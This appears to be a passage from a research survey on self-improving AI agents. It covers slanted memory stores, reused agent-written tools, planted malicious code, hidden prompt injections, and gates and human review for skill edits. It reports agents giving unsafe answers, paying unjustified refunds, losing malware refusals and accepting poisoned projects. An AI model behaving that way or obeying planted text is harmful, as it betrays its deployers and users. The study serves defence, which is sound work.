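Because the researchers wrote the memories, these results show how agents behave once a store is slanted, but not how often ordinary work would slant it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same design on eleven newer models. Some researchers worked on both studies, so the second is more of an update than an independent check. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers across the eleven models.

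| Field | No stored experience | With stored experience | With a warning in the prompt as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Results changed most in customer service, where customers' ratings and the company's interests diverge most easily. In sales, most models already behaved badly without a store, so the stored experience accounts for only part of the final figure. Models also differed widely from the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers, with or without stored experience. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in customer service but stayed at 0 in finance. Each field had only ten cases, so a single answer changes a model's score by ten percentage points.

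Stored lessons can affect an agent's safety even if they never mention it. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 software faults over three rounds and keep the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write malicious programs. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of these requests without the stored strategies and 54.4 per cent with them in its prompt. The share of requests that counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. A reviewer who read the advice on fixing software would have had little reason to expect this. However, the prompt also told the agent to use its past successes to complete the current task, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the strategies.

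### Asking the agent to be careful

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its memories are only for reference and that it must decide for itself. In the coding experiment, this raised refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. In the 40 cases about ratings and past success, it reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

A warning in the prompt is a request that the model may not follow, and its effects on the newer models were also uneven. In sales, it cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers from 100 per cent to none, but in customer service they stayed at 100 per cent. Two other models each gave two more unsafe answers in sales after the warning.

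Shao and colleagues also offer a checklist for companies that deploy self-improving agents. It includes human review of any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety limits, and human approval of high-stakes operations. The note "customers who receive refunds give high ratings" doesn't explicitly change a goal or a limit. Under this checklist, a person might therefore see the problem only when the agent asked to pay out money, and only if the company counted a €30 refund as high-stakes.

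Unchecked changes do not always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could edit the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave one of the edited files to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden hostile instructions. The attacks succeeded less often than before against all four models, dropping from 16 pages to 10 for Qwen3-32B.

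The likely reason is what the agents had been reading. The researchers counted 38 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook as dealing with safety or attacks. One model produced the edited file and the other three only used it, so this is a single favourable example. Still, it fits the refund simulation, where the agent also changed in the direction of whatever its surroundings emphasised.

### Tools that agents write and use again

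Many agents also store small programs, and a program that worked once can cause harm in a later task. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of similar tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second involved a security risk that the agent had to notice. The agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average across eight models, ranging from 56 to 76 per cent.

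There were two kinds of failure. In 34.5 per cent of cases, the stored tool was faulty from the start. In 31.0 per cent, the tool was sound but the agent used it without making a check that the new task required. Even inspecting every new tool perfectly would therefore have prevented only about half of the failures.

A tool can also go wrong when an agent reuses it for another kind of work. In one example, an agent wrote a program that found personal details in customer data using a fixed list, including names and phone numbers. It later used the same program on medical data. The program left in ages and postcodes, which someone might use to identify a patient. No one had checked whether the list was still long enough for the new data.

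Shao and colleagues propose, but did not test, two checks for this: a scan for security faults before a tool enters the store, and a review by a second model whenever an agent uses the tool in a new context. The review is meant to catch failures that the scan would miss.

Liu and colleagues found that their eleven models reused stored tools unsafely in 24 to 56 per cent of cases. They then told the agents to treat stored tools as potentially unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 56 to 16 per cent, but Kimi K2 got worse, from 40 to 52 per cent, or three more cases out of 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that no stored experience had misled, reused tools unsafely in 40 per cent of cases both before and after the warning. A company can't assume that a model that handles one kind of stored material well will handle another kind equally well.

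### Content that somebody has planted

Agents are poor at spotting hostile material in what they adopt from others. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then presented them to agents as candidates for new tools. The highest refusal rate among six models was 7.28 per cent. The same model refused 69.0 per cent when the researchers told it to assess each project's safety first.

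In the newer study, the eleven models accepted between 82 and 95 per cent of such projects. When warned, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro accepted only about 3 per cent, but three other models still accepted more than 80 per cent. For some models, then, the warning helped far more here than it did with stored experience. One possible explanation is that a model can find malicious code if it looks for it, while a misleading record of satisfied customers may contain no false statements.

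Text can be as dangerous as code, because an agent may save an instruction it read on a web page or in a message and act on it in a much later session. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a lasting store makes this harder to catch, because a filter that examines one conversation at a time can't connect the text's arrival in one session with the agent's action in another.

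Storing a doubtful claim can make it look more reliable. The survey describes how an agent may condense several entries into a general lesson, which is then more likely to turn up in later searches and seems more authoritative than the entries it came from. In one experiment that Lin and colleagues cite, stored notes sometimes made a user's claim sound more certain than the user had. Suppose a customer tells the invented company's agent that regular customers never need receipts. The agent can see who said so during the conversation, but once the claim is in the shared fact file without its source, it looks just like a rule from the finance department.

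The survey sorts defences by the point at which they act.

| Point in the life of an entry | Kinds of defence |
|---|---|
| Writing | Confirm the source and its right to write; have a person audit entries before they are final |
| Storage | Record origins, keep earlier versions and log every write |
| Retrieval | Filter suspect entries; compare an entry with related ones and look for disagreement |
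| Use | Keep outside text from steering the agent's tools; restrict what each tool may do |
| Sharing | Check who may see an entry; check it again before it moves from a private store to a shared one |
| Removal | Trace what came from the bad entry; restore an earlier version |

Researchers have concentrated on retrieval, where filters have difficulty catching plain falsehoods. A false sentence about refund policy need not contain a command or other suspicious wording, and one study in the survey found that such statements got past the content filters it tested. Giving less weight to untrusted sources could restore accuracy, but it could also shut out true information from them. The refund company's customers, for example, are an untrusted source on policy, but often only they can report what arrived broken.

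Lin and colleagues separate three checks: who wrote an entry, whether it is true, and whether the agent may act on it. Confirming the first doesn't establish the other two. For example, a refund clerk may be allowed to add notes to the store and still be wrong about the returns deadline.

Deleting a bad entry may not undo all the harm, because agents may already have built other entries on it. In a study of skills that agents distilled over several rounds, removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all.

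Thorough removal can also delete a lot of sound knowledge. LinEra, a system described in the survey, records which parts of a conversation the agent could see when it wrote each memory, and it deletes every memory that depended on a deleted part. When the agent had summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1 per cent of the conversation turns erased 73.0 per cent of the derived memories, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had written its notes from four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8 per cent of the memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A company that expects to remove bad entries now and then therefore has a reason to have its agents write short notes that each draw on only a few sources.

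## Can automatic tests take the place of human approval?

An automatic test can replace human approval of an edit to a skill if a program can reliably check whether the agent then does the task properly. Many tests are weaker than they look, because an agent's performance varies between attempts and a useless edit can score well by luck. But no test can show that someone with authority over a rule has agreed to change it.

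### Five kinds of check

The check that takes the fewest resources is a scan of the proposed text and scripts, which can find an invalid header or a stored password without running anything. A replay applies the new version to records of past tasks. A held-out test gives the agent tasks that were not used to write the edit, and a regression test repeats cases that the current version already handles correctly. A separate model can also review the edit for qualities that no program can score.

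| Check | Likely result for the receipt proposal |
|---|---|
| Format and security scan | Passes, because the file is valid and contains nothing hostile |
| Replay of the forty refunds | Passes, because every receipt was in order |
| Held-out refunds | Fails only if some small claims have missing or false receipts |
| Regression test | Fails only if one case is a small refund that the agent rightly refused |
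| Review by another model | May notice the missing step, but not the reason finance had for it |

The test result depends mostly on which cases the company has collected. A test built from forty valid refunds can't distinguish an agent that checks receipts from one that doesn't. If the company added a few small claims with forged receipts, the proposal would fail the test.

Replays also differ in whether the agent runs again. Rerunning the agent shows how it behaves under the new text, but requires a safe copy of the payment system and other tools. Checking the stored record is easier, but only shows how the agent's actions under the old text would be judged under the new one.

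### Skill-V and its replay of past runs

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, describe a library that checks revisions against stored records. Each skill has four parts:

s = (φ, p, ρ, ν)

Here φ states what the skill is for and when it applies, p is the procedure, and ν is the version history. The rubric, ρ, lists things that a program can look for in the record of a task, such as a required step or a forbidden action. Each criterion has a weight, and the score for a run is

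q = (weight of the criteria met) / (weight of all criteria that apply)

A run passes if q is at least 0.7 and the agent has not broken any criterion marked as hard. Skill-V then compares this verdict with the outcome of the task. The rubric may be too loose if the run passed but the task failed, or too strict if the run failed but the task succeeded. A mismatch gives a model a reason to propose a revision, but it doesn't show which skill was at fault, because several usually apply at once.

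Before a revision takes effect, ordinary code applies the old and new rubrics to the same stored runs. For each rubric, it calculates how often the rubric disagrees with the outcome, how many successful runs it wrongly fails, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successful runs and on failed runs. None of these figures may get worse, and if the revision changes a hard criterion, at least one must improve. The revision must also copy the protected parts of φ exactly, so that a model cannot turn a skill into a different one by editing it.

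For example, one skill's rubric treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck. A successful run contained such a pair, so the revised rubric required three identical actions. The new rubric still failed two-thirds of the successful runs in the replay, but the gate admitted it because a revision only has to be no worse than the rubric it replaces.

Ma and colleagues trained a small model with reinforcement learning while its skill library changed. The model reached 95.3 per cent on ALFWorld and 85.9 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 77.6 and 66.1 per cent for similar training without a library. To measure the library's contribution on ALFWorld, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only its skills. It scored 78.6 per cent without skills, 89.0 per cent with the initial library and 95.3 per cent with the final one, so the changes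 to the library added 6.3 points.

The gate itself seems to have mattered a great deal. The agent scored 95.3 per cent with it, when ten revisions took effect, and 75.0 per cent without it, when 46 did. Nine of those 46 made at least one of the three figures worse. However, the model was learning throughout both runs, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 64 tasks, in which case the gap would be 13 tasks.

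New skills did not have to pass this gate. When a task failed, a model could write a new skill, and agents could use it immediately, before it had a rubric. By the end of training on ALFWorld, the library had gained 150 new skills and ten accepted revisions. At the invented company, an agent whose edit to the refund skill failed the gate could still have added a new skill called "quick refunds for small orders". Adding skills without revising any did worse (68.8 per cent) than leaving the library alone (73.4 per cent).

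Skill-V's final library held about 200 entries, few enough for a person to read, while a rival system that scored 97.5 per cent on ALFWorld stored 5,000. But Skill-V cannot delete a skill, only restrict its use. Ma and colleagues also warn that old records may mislead if the rules change. If a company shortened its returns period from 30 days to 14, replaying past refunds would make the correct new rule look wrong.

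### SkillRevise and the record of a failed attempt

A system can instead run the agent again after every revision. In *SKILLREVISE* (2026), an agent attempts a task with a skill drafted by a model. If the agent fails, the system writes a diagnosis of what the verifier required, how the skill may have contributed to the failure, and what worked and should stay. It also searches seven general repair rules that the researchers prepared. A model then edits the skill, and the agent tries the same task again. The system allows up to three revisions, stops as soon as the agent passes, and keeps the version with the best result.

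In one task, the agent had to update a spreadsheet inside a presentation. It succeeded without a skill, but with the draft skill it damaged an exchange rate elsewhere in the sheet. The revised skill included instructions to record all the cells before editing and compare them afterwards, and the agent passed.

Of 86 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 31 without skills and 35 with the draft skills. It passed 47 after one round of revision and 53 (61.6 per cent) after up to three. When a model rewrote the drafts three times using the verifier's feedback but without the rest of the method, the agent passed only 33.

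That comparison may overstate the method's benefit. The simpler rewriting ended up passing fewer tasks than the 35 the drafts had passed, which suggests that, unlike SkillRevise, it did not keep the best version for each task. Keeping the best of several attempts raises the score even if the revisions don't help. For example, an agent with a one-in-five chance of passing a task has a 59 per cent chance of passing it at least once in four attempts.

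Results with other models are better evidence that the revised skills were useful. On 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 16 without skills and 33 with the skills revised for GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6 improved only from 16 to 19. But the system had revised the skills on these same tasks, whereas Skill∞, which did slightly better than curated skills, used separate tasks for practice and testing.

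On two tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded without a skill but failed with the one that SkillRevise selected. SkillRevise compares versions of a skill with one another, but not with using no skill. A company's tests should include a run without the skill, particularly for skills that its agents wrote.

### How often does a useless edit pass?

Suppose agents pass 60 per cent of test tasks with the refund skill, and one agent proposes an edit that changes nothing, such as a new heading. The company admits an edit if the agent passes at least 14 of 20 tasks with it. If every attempt independently has a 60 per cent chance of success, the chance of admission is

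P(X ≥ 14) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 14 to 20, ≈ 0.25

where X is the number of tasks passed and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 20. If agents propose ten such edits, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. The useless edits that get in will have scored 74 per cent on average, although the true pass rate is still 60.

This is a form of the "optimizer's curse", in which the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. One gate in *SkillSpec* (2026) runs each candidate once on a fixed set of tasks and saves the winner's score as the one to beat. If that score was lucky, a better version may later fail to beat it.

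Using more runs, fresh tasks or a paired comparison reduces the chance of admitting a useless edit, but some of these rules also reject more good edits. The last column shows the chance of admitting an edit that raises the true pass rate from 60 to 80 per cent.

| Admission rule | One useless edit | At least one of ten useless edits | One good edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 14 passes on 20 tasks | 25% | 94% | 91% |
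| At least 70 passes in 100 runs | 2.5% | 22% | 99% |
| At least 14 of 20, then again on 20 fresh tasks | 6.3% | 48% | 83% |
| Paired test on the same 20 tasks | 2.3% | 20% | 25% |

The company could get 100 runs by repeating each of its 20 tasks five times. This would reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it would not test other kinds of refund. A second set of new tasks can also expose an edit that suits only the original 20. However, if the company uses that set to choose among many edits, lucky results will build up there too.

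In a paired test, the agent attempts each task with both versions. The company ignores tasks on which both pass or both fail, and counts the new version's wins and losses on the rest. If the edit makes no difference, the new version is equally likely to win or lose each of those tasks. The test in the table admits an edit only if a record at least as good would occur by luck less than 5 per cent of the time. Five wins and no losses is enough, as is seven wins and one loss. With 20 tasks, this rule would admit only a quarter of the good edits, but with 100 it would admit roughly nine in ten.

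These figures assume that all tasks are equally difficult. In practice, an agent will pass some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time, so luck usually affects the results less than it does here.

A common rule is to keep any edit that raises the score on a small test set. If both versions of the refund skill were run once on 20 tasks, the useless edit would have a 44 per cent chance of being admitted under this rule. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the rule and found the same problem. In the experiment, small models solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed changes to their instructions. The rule used the same 40 problems throughout, and 120 fresh problems showed whether each accepted change had helped. When no real improvement was available, the agents accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 per cent of these did not help.

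ZayxShawn's alternative works like a series of bets. A new version starts with a value of 1, which is multiplied by 1.5 after each win and by 0.5 after each loss. The system admits the version once the value reaches 20. This takes eight wins if there are no losses, or ten if there is one. The chance of admitting a useless edit is at most 5 per cent no matter how long the test continues, so the test can stop early if the result is clear.

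When one real improvement was available among the useless proposals, this rule accepted it in every run and admitted nothing else. It needed about 18 per cent fewer evaluations than the common rule. When the real improvement was smaller, its stricter standard reduced the gain to 14 points, compared with 18 for the common rule. The 5 per cent limit applies to each edit, so the chance of admitting at least one of ten useless edits could still be as high as 40 per cent. The experiment covered only short instructions for small models, not skill libraries.

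*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied paired tests to skill documents, using four larger models and five benchmarks. Its gate can count a loss more heavily than a win, and it limits how many previously solved tasks an edit may break. Five wins and three losses would not be enough for an edit to pass, because a record at least that good occurs by chance 36 per cent of the time. Eight wins and no losses would occur by chance 0.4 per cent of the time.

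Under the common rule, accepted edits broke as many as 42.8 per cent of the tasks that the previous version had solved. The new gate reduced that maximum to zero and produced the highest final scores in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. However, a broken task does not always mean that the edit was harmful. In the refund example, the useless edit would seem to break 40 per cent of the tasks that the old version had just passed, because the agent would fail them by chance on the second attempt.

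*EvoSkill v2* (2026) handles noisy scores differently, by keeping every new set of skills and testing only the last one on held-out tasks. Choosing the set with the best validation score would have changed the result in two of six runs. The chosen skills would have passed 15 fewer of 312 held-out attempts in one run and one more in the other. Skipping this selection step did little harm there, although other models have ruined good skills by rewriting them repeatedly without feedback. The method is also for developing skills before use. If the invented company applied it to skills already in service, its customers would encounter every intermediate version.

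### What happens when an agent stores everything?

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares rules for deciding which records of past tasks to add to an agent's memory. The three agents tested were based on GPT-4o-mini. One answered clinicians' questions about health records (2,392 tasks), one planned the path of a car (2,000) and one identified attacks on a network of connected devices (1,200). Each started with 100 or 180 records and consulted records of similar tasks when it worked on a new one.

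| Rule for adding records | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| A model selects | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| "Human" selection | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Xiong and colleagues call the last rule human evaluation, but a program simulated the reviewer by comparing each result with the known correct answer. The experiment therefore shows the value of a very accurate filter, not of human approval. A clinician reviewing the same records would have to look up each answer to check it, and real reviewers make mistakes.

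Accurate selection mattered because the agents closely imitated the cases they retrieved. If a stored plan contained an error, the agent tended to repeat it, and the new record could carry the error into later tasks. For driving, the model and the simulated reviewer built memories of almost the same size (1,161 and 1,178 records), so the 14-point difference came from which records they chose. On the health records, the "model's selection" was the agent's own signal that it had finished, and even this crude filter did much better than adding every record.

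An inaccurate filter did more damage when it could also delete records. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. The score for network attacks rose from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent when the simulated reviewer judged those results, but fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent when the model judged them. A newer model would probably judge better, but a company should still measure its accuracy before letting it delete records.

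### What a passing score leaves open

Even if tests on thousands of real claims showed that skipping the receipt check saved money, the finance team would still decide whether to drop it.

The company can write tests that enforce decisions it has already made. For example, a test could count any refund without a valid receipt as a failure, and the receipt proposal would then fail without anyone having to read it. A person would make one decision about the test instead of many about individual edits. This works only if agents can't change the test. A person will also have to update it if finance later drops the receipt rule.

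A test may also measure the wrong thing. *SKILLREVISE* distinguishes flaky verifiers, which can give different results for the same version of a skill, from partial ones, which are consistent but check only some of the requirements. Repeating a test helps with flaky verifiers but not with partial ones. The more edits the company selects using a verifier that only confirms payment, the more likely it is to choose an edit that raises the score by paying refunds the company should have refused.

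Published benchmarks are of limited help in judging this risk. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, found that benchmark papers often don't report how reliable their verifiers are. None of the benchmarks they surveyed tracked whether a skill kept improving over several rounds of feedback.

Some work, such as writing a considerate reply to an angry customer, has no verifier. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) proposes predicting the user's later feedback instead. The system revises the skill used for these predictions and keeps a revision only if it does better on held-out cases. It can also penalise a false prediction that the user was satisfied more heavily than a false prediction that the problem remained. Testing on held-out cases can show whether the predictions are accurate, but a company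 that then selects skills by predicted satisfaction could still reward unjustified refunds.

A company without a verifier could ask people to grade a sample of replies made with the old and new versions, without telling them which is which. It could also limit the edit to a few low-stakes cases until slower evidence arrives, such as repeat complaints or the month's accounts. Another model's opinion can help find problems, but *SKILLREVISE* recommends against relying on it alone. The paper also suggests holding back an edit when the judges disagree, though this is untested.

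Human approval has some of the same weaknesses as automatic tests. A manager who only reads an edit has to guess how agents will behave under it, and her judgement may vary from one review to the next. If a clerk without authority over refunds approves the receipt proposal, it is still unauthorised, just as it would be if it had only passed a test.

But a manager can notice that a proposal affects other people's decisions and ask finance before she answers. If she has authority over refunds, her approval makes the new rule official, even if the rule turns out to be bad, but it doesn't make her prediction about the agents' behaviour more accurate. For an edit that helps agents read dates on faded receipts, the company could reasonably rely on a well-designed test alone. For the receipt proposal, the manager should see the test results, including those for forged receipts, before making the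 decision herself.

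## How well do people review proposed changes?

People miss many bad proposals, especially when there are many to review, when the bad ones look plausible, or when the reviewer sees little of what would change. Two people who read the same evidence also often disagree about whether an entry belongs in a store. Few studies have tested people on changes to an agent's skills or memory, so part of the evidence comes from similar tasks, such as approving an agent's commands, reviewing code and checking a computer's advice on medical images.

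### When five agents report the same thing

Suppose five of the invented company's agents read the same outdated help page, and each proposes the entry "customers may return goods within 14 days". Their proposals amount to one piece of evidence, which is wrong, but a manager may take their agreement as confirmation.

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes GovMem, a system that decides which claims in agents' traces should become lasting memory entries. A claim may recur because agents copied one source, received the same prompt, used the same tool or shared intermediate results, or because one agent repeated itself. In these cases, counting repetitions overstates the support for the claim.

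GovMem first gathers similar observations into one candidate entry and records where each observation came from. It groups observations with a shared origin so that they don't count as separate votes. It then looks for contrary evidence and checks whether the claim holds for the tasks, versions and conditions in which agents would use it. Finally, it either promotes the candidate, which means admitting it automatically, rejects it, or marks it "needs review" and leaves the decision to a person.

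Qi and colleagues found that claims with independent support were much more often fit to store. Of the 83 candidates they reviewed, 7 of the 46 with independent support were unfit, compared with 31 of the other 37. Part of this difference follows from the labelling rules, because a candidate counted as fit only if its support was independent or somebody had explicitly verified it.

### How many proposals reach a person?

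Qi and colleagues compared several admission rules on 120 candidate entries, which came from 79 recorded traces and the reports of their own research project. People labelled 67 of them as fit to store. For each rule, the researchers measured false promotion (the share of automatically admitted entries that were unfit) and review burden (the share of candidates that went to a person).

The last column of the table applies these results to a company with 1,000 proposals a week, assuming that a person needs three minutes for each one:

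hours = 1,000 × review burden × 3 / 60

| Admission rule | Admitted automatically | Unfit among these | False promotion | Review burden | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check sources and scope | 105 | 39 | 0.371 | 0.042 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 judges each candidate | 72 | 7 | 0.097 | 0.375 | 18.8 |
| Review all correlated evidence | 61 | 2 | 0.033 | 0.492 | 24.6 |
| GovMem's own rule | 31 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.692 | 34.6 |

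Reading all 1,000 proposals would take 50 hours, so GovMem's rule would save less than a third of the work. The simpler rule in the third row sends every candidate without independent support to a person and requires the rest only to pass the check of sources and scope. It matched GovMem on false promotion with ten fewer hours of review and automatically admitted 59 of the 67 fit candidates, compared with GovMem's 30. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not beat this one.

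The choice between the model judge and the simpler rule is harder. At these rates, the judge would admit about 58 unfit entries a week without anyone reading them, and the simpler rule would admit about 17. Using the simpler rule would keep out the other 41 but require six more hours of review. That would be well worth the extra time for rules about refunds, but perhaps not for notes on how to format a letter.

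All these rates are based on a few mistakes. GovMem's rule made one and the simpler rule made two, so the rule with the lower false promotion rate could easily be different in another sample. On the 35 candidates that the researchers held back for a final test, GovMem's false promotion rate was 0.111, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.375.

The rates also leave out the reviewer's mistakes. GovMem sent 83 candidates to a person, and the counts imply that 46 were unfit. If the reviewer approved all 83, false promotion would rise from 3 to 41 per cent of everything admitted. If she approved every fit candidate and rejected four-fifths of the unfit ones, it would still be about 13 per cent. A cautious rule that sends most proposals to a person therefore works well only if that person reviews them accurately.

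### Two reviewers and 133 candidates

Qi and colleagues then used harder material from public records of the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands. They chose 133 of 361 candidates for close human review. Of these, 11 had passed an automatic rule that checks for signs of verification, 72 were suspicious candidates that an earlier version of the rule had promoted, and 50 were borderline.

In the final human review, none of the 133 entries was judged safe to admit automatically; 114 were rejected and 19 were left marked as needing review. The rejected entries included all eleven that had passed the automatic check. The evidence offered as verification for those eleven was usually standard output from a testing program, a list of files, a failed edit or the agent's own account of its debugging. An entry like "the fix was tested and works" can look well supported even when the trace shows that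 the agent never changed the file.

Two people had labelled all the candidates separately before this verdict, and they gave the same label to only 78 (58.6 per cent). Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p(observed) − p(chance)) / (1 − p(chance))

The two reviewers' kappa was 0.208, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This kappa and the observed agreement imply that the reviewers would have agreed on about 48 per cent of candidates by chance, given how often each used the three labels.

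Most of the disagreements were about whether to reject a suspicious candidate or investigate it further. In those cases, neither reviewer would have let the candidate straight into the store, so the low kappa overstates the danger. But the choice affects how much work follows and whether a useful lesson is kept. The reviewers agreed on where a candidate's support came from in only 56.4 per cent of cases. A company that sends all correlated evidence to a person would first have to decide which evidence is correlated, and even people who study the record may disagree.

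The finding that none of the 133 candidates was safe may partly reflect how the researchers selected and labelled them. They picked the candidates partly because the proposals looked doubtful, so ordinary proposals could do better. The standard for a safe entry was also strict, requiring supporting evidence, a clear scope and no visible strong counterexample. When the reviewers disagreed, the final decision used the narrowest label that would not mislead a later agent. A company with a more relaxed standard might have accepted some of the candidates.

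Qi and colleagues planned to test whether false entries lead agents to make worse decisions later, but had not done so. Their results therefore show that reviewers considered the entries unfit, not how much harm the entries would have done. After two readings and a final decision, 19 candidates were still marked "needs review". This suggests that the available record sometimes lacks the answer, so a second reviewer may not settle the matter.

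### A wrong suggestion can be worse than none

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem reliable, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

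| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A manager who has just approved a run of good edits from an agent is in a similar position to a radiologist after the first ten images. The figures may not apply to the manager's work, because the researchers used a made-up AI system and chose how often it would be wrong.

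Another experiment, with 223 health professionals, compared decisions made with AI advice to decisions made without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level. The article also reports that people defer to a computer more when its answer is harder to check. For example, the receipt proposal is harder to check than a proposal to correct a customer's address.

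*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors that this bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to. If a review screen lists three possible problems with an edit, the manager may check those three carefully and not notice that the edit also removed the receipt check.

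People can also reject correct advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people rely on conversational AI, notes that researchers have studied this error less but that it can do as much harm. In a skill library, agents would keep using a faulty procedure because a sceptical reviewer rejected the repair.

### Explanations and evidence

When a reviewer asks the agent for reasons, a good explanation can make a bad proposal more convincing. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of questions in conversations with language models, cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations, but did not improve how well the person and machine performed together. *The Decision to Verify* cites research in which people who received explanations from ChatGPT were less accurate when its answer was wrong. People answering medical questions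 with AI available also checked facts less and did worse.

A reviewer who judges whether an explanation makes sense has not checked whether it is complete. For example, an explanation for the receipt proposal could correctly state that the agents processed forty refunds, that every receipt was valid, and that the check took time, but omit finance's reason for the rule and the fact that no invalid receipts were tested.

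Sources seem to help people more than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* reports that links to sources can make people more likely to reject a language model's wrong answers, although both sources and explanations can make them less willing to ask further questions. Interventions that make people think before they accept advice can also reduce their reliance on wrong answers, but people tend to like these interventions less.

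*SKILLLENS* (Yan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better access to evidence helps people who maintain agent skills. The SkillLens tool links the results of each version of a skill to the tasks that improved or got worse, the changes in the skill's text, and the agent's traces and outputs. Of twenty participants with experience of agents, skills or similar debugging work, ten used SkillLens and ten used plain tables, raw records and a chat-based set of tools.

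Each participant received results showing how eight versions of a web-search skill performed on 100 questions. They had 40 minutes to choose a change in performance, find evidence about it, revise the skill and run the revised version. They then decided whether to keep the revision, change it again or roll it back.

| Measure | SkillLens | Tables and chat |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
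| Received the top score for evidence | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Median time, among those who finished | 26 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Time pressure, from 1 to 7 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Confident that the evidence supported their explanation | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

SkillLens made the work feel easier on some scales, but the differences in physical demand, effort and frustration were too small to rule out chance. Both groups submitted evidence of nearly the same quality, but the SkillLens users were more confident in theirs. This could be a warning sign, because the tidy display may have made similar evidence look stronger, though the users may also have had good reason to feel surer.

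The more useful difference was in how people decided whether to keep a revision. Before keeping one, SkillLens users checked whether other tasks had improved or got worse. Several people in the other group kept a revision that fixed only one or a few tasks while a larger pattern of errors remained. Some also took one good run as proof that their explanation was right. Yan and colleagues do not say how many people did each of these things, and they did not show that SkillLens led to better final skills.

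GovMem's rule would send 692 proposals a week to a person, which would take 300 hours at this study's 26 minutes each. A review alone should take less time, because participants also wrote and ran a revision. The assumed three minutes is realistic for a single fact with a clear source, but probably not for a change to a procedure with twenty steps and a script.

### After fifty requests for approval

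Reviewers who receive many requests often stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

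Anthropic also reports a direct test, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

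Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automatic checks the default. The testers were not risking their own projects, so people who maintain a company's refund policy may be more careful. But the testers' task was also easier in one way, because the command was obviously dangerous, while an edit that drops the receipt check can look like a sensible simplification. Users' rejection of plans is more encouraging, since a plan, like a proposed skill edit, describes what an agent will do later. However, Anthropic did not report whether users rejected the right plans.

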